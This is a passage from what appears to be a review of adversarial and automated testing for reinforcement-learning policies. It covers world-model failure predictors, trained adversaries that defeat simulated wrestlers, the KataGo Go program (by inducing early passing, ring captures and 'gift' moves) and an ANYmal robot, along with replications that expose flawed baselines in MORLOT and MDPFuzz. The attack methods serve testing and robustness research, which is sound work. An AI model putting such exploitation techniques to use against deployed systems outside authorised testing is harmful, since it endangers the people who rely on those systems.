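INDAGO's predictor learns only from how each episode began and ended, although a training log can also hold every step in between. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses those steps to train a world model, a network that predicts how a situation changes from one moment to the next. Given starting conditions, the network predicts the policy's first action, the resulting situation, the next action, and so on until the episode ends. The researchers call this an imagined episode, and generating one requires neither the simulator nor the policy.

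At each imagined step t, the model gives a probability dₜ that the episode ends there and a failure score yₜ that applies if it does. The probability of getting as far as step t and ending there is

eₜ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₜ₋₁) · dₜ,

and the score for the episode is Σ eₜ · yₜ. Suppose the model gives a 70 percent chance of ending at step 80, with a failure score of 0.9, and a 30 percent chance of ending at step 200, with a score of 0.1. The total is 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66. The model has some randomness built in, so DreamTest averages the score over several imagined episodes.

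Imagining the episode helps most when failures take time to develop. The researchers measured how well each predictor ranked failures above passes, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores the failure rate. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest scored 0.393, while a simple classifier that used the same trained network without imagining the episode scored 0.177. On Humanoid, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.210 and 0.205, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

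In the main comparison, each method proposed 50 sets of conditions, and the simulator ran each set once. The table shows the average number of new failures over ten repetitions. A failure counted as new if the log did not already record its conditions as failing. DreamTest's best versions used the average score from ten world models.

| Task | DreamTest, best version | Strongest rival | Gain over rival | Random testing |
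|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% (not statistically significant) | 4 at most |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% | fewer than 1 |

DreamTest found 29 times as many failures as random testing on Parking, at least 5 times as many on Humanoid and at least 12 times as many on DonkeyCar. It beat the strongest competing method, which also used a learned predictor, by a much smaller margin. Most of the advantage over random testing therefore comes from using a failure predictor, and imagined episodes add a useful but less certain improvement.

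The choice of search method also matters, and an engineer has to make it in advance. Hill climbing worked best with DreamTest on Parking, but on DonkeyCar the best approach was to rank 3,000 random candidates and run the top 50. With a genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar, DreamTest found 3.8 new failures, while a simpler predictor found 6.7 with the same search.

The predictors are still limited on unfamiliar failures. When Xu and colleagues tested them on parking spaces that had never been the target in training, DreamTest's ranking score was 0.067, not significantly better than a simpler model's 0.058.

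### Stale labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues identified two faults in how earlier studies had measured success. The first is that labels in a training log go out of date. The log records how the policy did at that point in training, but the policy may have since learned to handle the situation. When they re-ran logged conditions with the final policies, the outcome changed for 2.0 percent of them on Parking, 7.9 percent on Humanoid and 10.0 percent on DonkeyCar.

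Those percentages look small because most logged episodes were passes and stayed passes. By the paper's figures, however, roughly 60 percent of the recorded failures on Parking and Humanoid, and 38 percent on DonkeyCar, became passes. Scoring a predictor against the old labels therefore largely measures how well it predicts mistakes the policy no longer makes. Some outcomes will have changed by chance rather than through learning, because the Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators give varying results for the same conditions and Xu and colleagues ran each set only once. DreamTest still had the best average ranking score on all three tasks with the new labels.

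Some labels also changed from pass to failure. On DonkeyCar, 291 of the roads logged as passes (about 6 percent) caused a failure when re-run. Re-running 50 randomly chosen passes would therefore find about three failures that count as new. That is far fewer than DreamTest's 12.2 but more than random testing finds on fresh roads, and this method needs no predictor.

The second fault affects searches that start from known failures, since they may find the same failures again. DreamTest with the genetic algorithm caused 36.8 failures per 50 runs on DonkeyCar, but 33.0 of them were exact repeats of failures in the log. INDAGO's 42 failures on the same task came from the same kind of search, also starting from logged failures. Biagiola and Tonella did not exclude repeats from their count, so some of those 42 may well be repeats too.

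The rule for counting failures as new is still lenient, because conditions qualify if any value differs from a logged failure after rounding to four decimal places. In Parking, moving the tested car's starting point by a millimetre can be enough. Xu and colleagues partly address this by also grouping failures by behaviour. DreamTest covered more groups than the methods it was compared with in most comparisons, with DonkeyCar under the genetic algorithm as the main exception.

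### Whether the training log is free

None of these studies counts the episodes in the training log towards the search's test budget, and this choice determines whether the search beats random testing. The 2018 humanoid predictor learned from the last 200,000 episodes of training. If those counted, the search would need about 200,000 episodes to find its first failure, and random testing would need 110,000. For driving, the search would need 150,000 and random testing 1,000.

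The policy's developer can reasonably leave out the training episodes. Unlike an adversary's practice episodes, the developer had to run them anyway to produce the policy, and recording them takes almost no extra effort. The fair comparison is then with other methods that can use the same log, which is why the replay baseline matters so much.

The argument applies only when the tester has a log of failures from the policy's training. An outside assessor may have the finished policy but not its log. A policy trained by behavioural cloning, such as the imitation follower from the 2020 experiment, has no such log because its training involved no trial episodes. In either case, someone would have to run new episodes to train a predictor, and those would count toward the testing total.

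Xu and colleagues report failures per simulator run rather than per hour, which leaves out the time spent training the predictor. A DonkeyCar world model takes about an hour to train, so training ten in sequence takes ten hours. At roughly 33 seconds per run, the simulator could complete about 1,100 random tests in that time. Random testing found at most 0.7 failures per 50 runs, so 1,100 runs would find up to 15, slightly more than DreamTest's 12.2. A single world model looks better on this measure, with 7.7 failures for one hour of training. The ten models can also be reused in later test campaigns. The case for training them is strongest when each test takes a lot of time or money, as with a physical robot, and weakest when simulation is fast.

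### Reward as a guide, and an alternative without learning

Many other automated testers have no log and use the policy's reward to guide their search, on the assumption that a low reward means a failure is near. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that reward becomes a less useful guide as policies improve. In Cart Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced for 500 steps, every successful episode earns exactly 500, so the reward can't show which of two successful episodes came closer to failure.

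Their alternative uses a person's judgement of which conditions are hardest. For Cart Pole, these are the most extreme starting positions and speeds. It tries these early and spreads the remaining tests evenly by placing each new one far from those already run. They evaluated it on policies that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD are rival methods that rely mainly on reward.

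| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest conditions first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

On Cart Pole, all three reward-guided methods took more than three times as many tests as random testing. On Lunar Lander they were slightly worse than random testing, because some safe landings also earned low rewards and drew the search toward them. Reward guidance worked well on Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The failures there lay inside a region of low rewards, which led MDPFuzz directly to them.

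But MDPFuzz and CureFuzz also needed 2,000 preparatory runs, which the table leaves out. Including them raises MDPFuzz's total on Mountain Car from 96 tests to about 2,100, nearly the same number as random testing needed.

Lin and colleagues did not test INDAGO or any other predictor trained on a log, so their results don't show that such predictors fail on well-trained policies. A predictor trained on pass-or-fail outcomes doesn't depend on reward in the same way. Their own method has a different weakness, because a person can misjudge where the hard cases are. On Mountain Car, they expected failures near the bottom of the valley, but the failures were off to one side. The evenly spread tests still found a failure in about a fifth of the time random testing took.

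That method does not learn from past outcomes, so it is not adversarial testing in the sense used here. Its success shows that ordinary knowledge of the task can provide part of the gain over random testing, so a learned search should have to outperform this method as well as random testing.

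## Experiments that train an opponent against the controller

The searches in the previous section choose how an episode begins and then let it run. A trained opponent, like the lead car in the 2020 car-following study, acts at every step, so it can respond to what the target policy does. Researchers have also trained opponents against simulated wrestlers, a Go program and a four-legged robot, and these experiments include some of the baselines that the car-following study lacks.

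### A frozen target as part of the environment

The tester first freezes the target policy, so that its weights no longer change. A second policy, the adversary, acts in the same environment and earns a reward when the target fails. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the target takes action b in state s. When the adversary takes action a, the probability that the next state is s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

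summed over the target's possible actions b. For the adversary, the target is now part of the transition rule, just as gravity is. Training the adversary is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner, and it doesn't require access to the target's weights. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, argue that a frozen target is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

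If the adversary succeeds, it proves that this version of the policy can fail in this way, and its success rate is a lower bound on how often the worst possible opponent could make the policy fail. The result doesn't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, or whether the next version will share it. An adversary that never succeeds proves much less, because another training run might produce one that does.

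An adversary that acts at every step can set up a failure in stages. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an adversary that could disturb a simulated walking robot first turned it towards the edge of a staircase, then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, the adversary attacked without turning the robot first. A search over starting conditions could find this fall on the stairs only if the robot's ordinary commands happened to bring it to the same place at the right angle.

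This freedom also has drawbacks. An adversary rewarded only for outright failures gets no useful feedback until it first causes one. It may then keep using a single attack or behave in ways that no real opponent would.

### Wrestling and football between simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies for four two-player games in a physics simulator. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other two are sumo wrestling games, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The target policies had learned through self-play, here against old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, excluding the tuning, in which the team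 tried 100 combinations of training settings on two of the games.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 percent of games as the blocker, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker. The adversary lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values, which made it blind to its opponent. The blind runner won 99 percent of games against the same adversary. Against a normal blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 percent. So the adversary was winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. This is also good evidence that the failures were valid, because the same policy could win easily when it couldn't see the opponent.

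The study had no human baseline, but it compared the adversary with two simple opponents, one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Each won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass, even though both must also have ended up on the ground. So the runner could generally cope with a fallen opponent, and failed only against particular poses that training had found. In Kick and Defend, the simple opponents won as many as 30 to 50 percent of games, so the adversary's advantage there is less impressive.

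The adversary found a kind of failure that the normal opponents had not revealed in over half a billion steps of training. These results do not show that an adversary finds a first failure sooner. A normal blocker already beat the runner in nearly half of all games, so a tester would have seen a failure almost immediately without an adversary.

The method was less successful at sumo, where a player that falls over loses. Against one humanoid wrestler, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and in 88 percent of games the target fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other humanoids, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games, less than the best normal opponents did. It did much worse against the ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an ant's pose has fewer dimensions (15, compared with 24 for a humanoid), which gives the adversary less to manipulate.

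Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one. But they won differently, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, so the retraining may have removed the original weakness.

### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated humanoids were not especially good at their games, so their failures might have reflected a general lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The training run that produced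 the attacked network had generated over 106 million games by November 2026, according to KataGo's website, although that network dates from June 2022.

KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With no search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

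The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not access the weights. A new adversary would lose almost every game against the full program and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

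The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules in use, KataGo got no points for an area that still held a few of the adversary's stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

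Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often the estimate fell only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. The companion website, *Adversarial policies in Go* (2023), lists five games with positions where KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

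The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, which the team estimates is about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

#### What people and simple rules could find

Wang and colleagues tried several hand-written attacks as a baseline. One of them won almost half its games as white against the original KataGo, but none worked well after they blocked early passing. This suggests that a tester could have found the passing weakness without training anything, but that the ring was much harder to find.

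The evidence of what human players had found without the adversary is informal. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and some had noticed that programs of this type misjudged ring-shaped groups. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had turned this into a way of winning. After the adversary found one, a Go expert on the research team learned it by studying the adversary's games, and then won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage. By comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and a time advantage to make the contest roughly even.

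### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of games against the same network when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

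Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own. The first defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network did. The last column of the table includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

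| Target | Type of attack | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
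| May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The share for the original attack is 10 percent here because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than the earlier paper did. The figure for the vision transformer's adversary is 467 percent because the vision transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the adversary's total compute came from the original attack.

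The defences helped. After the nine rounds, for instance, the new adversary's win rate fell from 81 percent at 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096. But the compute needed to beat an updated KataGo was not rising. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was trained starting from the one that beat the May 2023 network, and by the paper's figures it needed only about 290 additional GPU-days.

A tester could count the ring attacks as one weakness or several. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are all easy to defend against, but a network that has learned to handle one kind can still lose to another. Across both papers, the adversaries found only three broad weaknesses: early passing, rings and the "gift". In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to recapture one, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The researchers found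 this attack by starting training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, which suggests that the starting point can affect which weakness training finds.

In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), KataGo's developer proposed that the weakness comes partly from a shortage of examples in self-play and partly from the type of network. According to the developer, a simple local rule for judging whether a group is safe works in over 99.9 percent of cases, so self-play rarely produces positions that would teach the network the correct rule. The vision transformer result counts against the type of network as a cause, since a different type had the same weakness. The shortage of examples remains a plausible cause, and it would also explain why millions of self-play games had not removed the problem.

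According to KataGo's website, its self-play switched to transformer networks in August 2026, after these experiments. The earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume that the switch solved the problem, but the new networks are much stronger and need to be tested with a new attack.

### Making a four-legged robot fall

Shi and colleagues attacked two learned policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple walking policy that uses no cameras or other terrain sensors. The other was the policy that the winning team used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

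In simulation, the adversary pushed the body of the robot running the simple policy with a force of up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction, and made it fall every time. Four standard tests within the same force limit, such as a constant push in a random direction or a short random impact, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, which by the rule of three puts their failure rate below about 0.3 percent. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the random pushes changed at most once every two seconds, while the adversary could change its push at every control step. Faster changes may therefore explain some of its advantage.

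As a human baseline, the team also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the simulated robot fall, using joysticks to push it and change its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. For this comparison, the researchers limited the adversary to five changes a second and hid the robot's joint readings from it. It still made the robot fall after 1.4 seconds on average, while the successful volunteers took between 4 and 11.5 seconds. The result shows that the weakness is hard to find by hand in a few minutes. It doesn't show that the adversary needed less total testing, because the 1.4 seconds excludes its training and the volunteers had only about eight hours in total.

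#### The contest-winning policy

The researchers set tighter limits for the second policy. The adversary could do three things:

- command speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second in any horizontal direction, and turns of up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second
- falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees
- apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object

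Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. The researchers also penalised adversaries whose outputs changed too sharply because, without the penalty, the adversaries tended to jump between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do. Within these limits, no single type of attack made the robot fall, but any two together did. The policy would therefore have passed separate tests of commands, sensor errors and pushes.

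On the real robot, the researchers used only the commands and the false orientation readings, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and they stopped the test before the robot could hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright both in simulation and in the real test.

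Errors of 3 degrees are plausible. The largest errors were almost that big when the researchers compared the robot's own estimates with motion-capture measurements on flat indoor ground, and such errors tend to grow outdoors. However, the real errors did not follow the adversary's sequence, and the study doesn't report how often random errors and commands within the same limits would make this policy fail, as both baselines apply only to the simple policy. The hardware test confirms that the failure was not an artefact of the simulator, but it doesn't show how much better the adversary is than random testing on a strong policy. The attack falsified a sensor reading, so it is mainly evidence about tolerance for bad sensors.

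With the same limits, the method also made a simulated robot fall when a conventional controller calculated its movements from a physical model, so this weakness is not unique to neural networks.

#### Choosing the adversary's reward

Training the adversary on the negative of the robot's own reward did not work. The robot's reward also depends on many things besides staying upright, such as matching the commanded speed and using little torque. The adversary made the robot walk badly without making it fall, because bad walking lowered this reward more than a fall did.

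The reward that worked penalised the adversary for every step the robot survived and gave it small bonuses when the robot tilted, shook or strained its joints. Without the bonuses for tilting and shaking, the adversary still succeeded, but it needed 650 rounds of training instead of 240. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots against adversaries, also gives the adversary its own reward for safety failures, on the grounds that an adversary trained only to lower the robot's reward may stay weak.

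Each training run settled on a single strategy, as in the car-following study. Shi and colleagues changed the weights of the bonuses and got other failures, including a collision between the robot's body and its own leg. Changing the weights helps, but someone has to think of each kind of failure in advance.

Retraining worked better here than it had in Go. The researchers exposed the contest-winning policy to the adversary in 5 percent of its training, and new adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The narrow limits on the adversary may have made this easier, since it had far fewer options than a Go player. KataGo's history is also a reason for caution, because an adversary that had stopped winning against it became dangerous again after more training.

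### Searching for the most likely failure

In Adaptive Stress Testing, the adversary also aims to find the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a learning algorithm that chooses what the environment does at each step, and a simulator that returns how probable that was and whether the system failed. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the algorithm can use their logarithms as rewards and add them up.

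Suppose one crash needs five manoeuvres, each with a probability of one in ten. The sequence has a probability of one in 100,000 and scores 5 × ln(0.1), or −11.5. Another crash needs two manoeuvres, each with a probability of one in 100. This sequence has a probability of one in 10,000 and scores −9.2, so the search ranks it higher. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that the method also subtracts a "miss distance" from the score when an episode ends safely, to guide the search before it has found any failure. For two aircraft, this could be how far apart they stayed.

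The approach discourages absurd opponents without banning them, but it depends on a good model of how probable each action is. It also finds likely failures but does not estimate the overall failure rate.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes applying the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision in simulation, and the results contributed to the system's certification. This is a rare case of such a search informing a real approval decision, although ACAS X chooses its warnings from precomputed tables, not with a neural network. For self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and did so more efficiently. Both methods are guided searches,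 so the comparison doesn't measure the advantage of either over random testing.

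## Replications and benchmarks against random testing

An adversary can appear to beat random testing because of how an experiment counts failures. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) reported that their learned tester, MORLOT, made a driving system break significantly more requirements than random testing did. Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that random testing did just as well when both methods used the same collision detector.

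### How MORLOT works

In the experiment, an end-to-end autopilot called TransFuser drives a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. MORLOT controls a car in front, a pedestrian, the weather and the light. At each simulation step, it picks one of 17 actions, nearly all of them small changes, such as pressing the front car's throttle slightly harder or thickening the fog. The aim is to make the autopilot violate six requirements, which include staying in lane, reaching the destination on time and not hitting the front car.

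MORLOT learns by Q-learning, which stores experience in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm adjusts the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the entry. The tester usually takes the action with the highest entry in the current state's row.

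MORLOT keeps six tables, one for each requirement. At each step it uses the table for whichever unviolated requirement gave the highest reward at the previous step, on the assumption that this requirement is the closest to being violated. For the no-collision requirement, the reward is one divided by the distance between the tested car and the other object, or one million if they collide.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of three routes (a straight road, a left turn and a right turn), for four hours per run. Each simulation took five minutes on average, so a run had time for only about 48. MORLOT violated significantly more of the six requirements than random testing on every route. The biggest difference was in collisions with the front car, which MORLOT caused in 22 of its 30 runs and random testing in none. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could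 control the front car well enough to cause these collisions.

### The collision detector

Giamattei and colleagues found a setting in the published code that changes how the program detects violations. By default, the random tester relied on calculated distances alone and counted a collision only when the distance reached zero. In most collisions the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the random tester missed them. MORLOT didn't have this problem because its code set the distance to zero whenever the simulator's collision sensor went off.

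The replication ran MORLOT with its own detector and random testing with both detectors, using 20 four-hour runs per route. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, with sensors | Random testing, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The results in the last column match the original paper's. Turning on the sensors raised random testing's score by a factor of 2.8 to 4.8, although the tests were of the same kind. On the left turn, random testing's average number of collisions with the front car rose from 0 to 9.2, compared with 9.6 for MORLOT. These averages are so close that even a much larger experiment would be unlikely to show an advantage that mattered to an engineer.

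Unlike the 2020 car-following study, the original study included a random baseline, with the same actions and amount of time. But a baseline is informative only if the same oracle judges both methods. Two older search methods in the original study also recorded no collisions with the front car, so the same fault may have affected them. The replication did not rerun them.

### A table of states that almost never repeated

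MORLOT failed to beat random testing because of how its code labelled states. A Q-table helps only when the tester returns to a state it has visited before, since a new row contains no experience. The original paper describes rounding the speeds and dividing the road into a grid, which would make repeats more likely. According to Giamattei and colleagues, however, the code joined the continuous values of all 19 state variables into one label. Two states in which the front car travelled at 8.31 and 8.32 metres per second therefore had separate rows, even if everything else was identical.

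The researchers counted the rows in the tables as MORLOT ran. The number grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so nearly every step created a new row. Rounding alone might not have fixed this. Even with only ten possible values for each variable, there are 10¹⁹ combinations, while 48 episodes of up to 2,500 steps visit at most 120,000 states.

The rule for choosing between the six tables caused another problem. After violating the easy requirements, MORLOT tended to spend the rest of its four hours trying to cause collisions with fixed objects, such as traffic signs. The average reward for this goal was high because the car often passed near such objects, but the goal was almost certainly unreachable, and neither MORLOT nor random testing caused such a collision in any run.

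### A neural network in place of the table

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the value of every action. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so what it learns at 8.31 metres per second also applies at 8.32. They also reduced the six goals to one, a collision with the front car. Q-learning with a table still did no better than random testing on this simpler task, so the multiple goals were not the only reason for MORLOT's poor results.

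Averaged over 20 runs, the deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes. On the straight route, it caused its first collision about an hour sooner. These gains are more convincing than many in this field because the four hours of testing included all of the network's learning. For about the first 50 minutes, the network mostly took random actions and did no better than random testing.

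On the left-turn route, the network caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing. At every step without a collision, its reward was one divided by the distance between the front car and the tested car, so it learned to bring them closer together by steering the front car to one side and back towards the tested car. On the other two routes, this made the front car hit roadside obstacles and stop partly in the lane, where the tested car ran into it. On the left turn, the same kind of steering brought the cars closer without a collision. The million-point reward for a crash came too rarely to outweigh the small rewards at every step.

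Random testing did well on the left turn partly because the front car didn't follow the curve. Only four of the 17 actions affect the front car's throttle or steering, and random steering to the left and right mostly cancels out, so the car went nearly straight. It hit an obstacle that stands straight ahead at the start of the curve and stopped with its tail in the tested car's lane.

The collisions on all three routes exposed essentially one weakness. TransFuser did not avoid a car that had stopped partly in its lane. The deep Q-network triggered this weakness more often on two routes, but the experiment gives little reason to think the network found more kinds of failure.

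The researchers suggested letting the tester choose whole manoeuvres instead of tiny changes, since a single small change has hardly any visible effect. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested InterFuser, another end-to-end autopilot, in this way. Their deep Q-learning testers place other vehicles near the car and choose among six behaviours, including lane changes and emergency braking. Both testers significantly outperformed random testing in a pilot study, so the researchers left random testing out of the main experiments. The paper does not give the pilot's figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

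### What coverage guidance adds to a fuzzer

MORLOT acts throughout an episode, but most fuzzers change only the starting conditions. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced one of the best-known fuzzers for learned policies. The fuzzer keeps a pool of starting conditions, picks one, changes it slightly and runs the policy. It records any failure. If the policy succeeds but earns less reward than it did from the unchanged conditions, the fuzzer adds the new conditions to the pool, because a lower reward may mean that a failure is close. It also favours conditions where a small change has a large effect on the reward.

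MDPFuzz adds coverage guidance, which rewards the search for reaching situations it has not seen before. New conditions can also join the pool if they led the policy through an unusual sequence of states. To measure this, MDPFuzz estimates how common a sequence is among those it has already seen:

d = p(s₀) · [p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀)] · [p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁)] · …

Here p(s) is the estimated density of visits near state s, and p(s, s′) is the density for s followed by s′. A low value of d means the sequence is unfamiliar. Suppose every starting gap in the pool gives the car follower the same reward, but one makes it brake, accelerate and brake again, which it has never done before. A fuzzer that uses only reward would discard this case, while MDPFuzz would keep it and try variations.

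The MDPFuzz paper tested driving policies in CARLA, an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, a team of simulated agents and a two-legged walking robot. In 12-hour runs, MDPFuzz found many more crashes than the same fuzzer without coverage guidance. On ACAS Xu, the version without guidance had almost stopped finding new crashes after four hours, while MDPFuzz found 37 more in the next eight hours.

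The paper has no proper random baseline, but each run began with two hours of random sampling to fill the pool. For one driving policy, this sampling produced one crash, compared with about 162 in the following 12 hours of fuzzing. One crash is too few to establish a rate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that fuzzing helped on that task.

### The simpler fuzzer did better

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found several serious faults in the original code. In the task with a team of agents, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state kept changing as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, in which the agents had already crashed or finished. For the walking robot, about 20 percent of the attempted changes to the starting conditions left them the same.

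The simpler fuzzer was missing from the code for three of the four tasks. In the fourth, it calculated coverage but ignored the result. These unused calculations took time away from testing, which is a serious handicap in a 12-hour comparison. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison handicapped the simpler fuzzer in this way on every task, because the original team suggested the same approach when asked how to recreate the simpler fuzzer.

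With the code repaired and the unused calculations removed, the simpler fuzzer beat MDPFuzz on three of the four tasks, all but CARLA. On those three, it took less than 6 hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in 12.

They then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and added three tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a taxi that collects passengers on a grid. Each method had 5,000 tests instead of a fixed number of hours, so slow calculations were no longer a disadvantage. The fuzzers' initial random sampling counted towards the 5,000. They repeated each run five times, or three times for CARLA.

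The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven tasks, including 33 percent more on CARLA and 175 percent more on ACAS Xu. The coverage calculations therefore failed to improve the choice of tests, and they more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where slow simulation makes the added time less noticeable. The researchers also tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage model and found no convincing reason to use it.

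Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. This is good evidence for guided search, because all the methods ran the same number of tests and the researchers were checking someone else's method. The result supports the simplest kind of guidance, which makes small changes to promising cases and keeps the changes that lower the reward.

The exception was Lunar Lander, where all three methods did equally well. The policy there failed in only about 0.5 percent of cases, the lowest rate of the seven, so random testing would find around 25 failures in 5,000 tests. The researchers tested the policy on four million evenly spaced starting conditions to see whether the failures were scattered evenly, which would give a search no pattern to follow. The failures were clustered, so a better search could have exploited the pattern. Low rewards for some safe landings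 may have misled the fuzzers, as they did the reward-guided searches in Lin and colleagues' study.

### Five fuzzers and random testing

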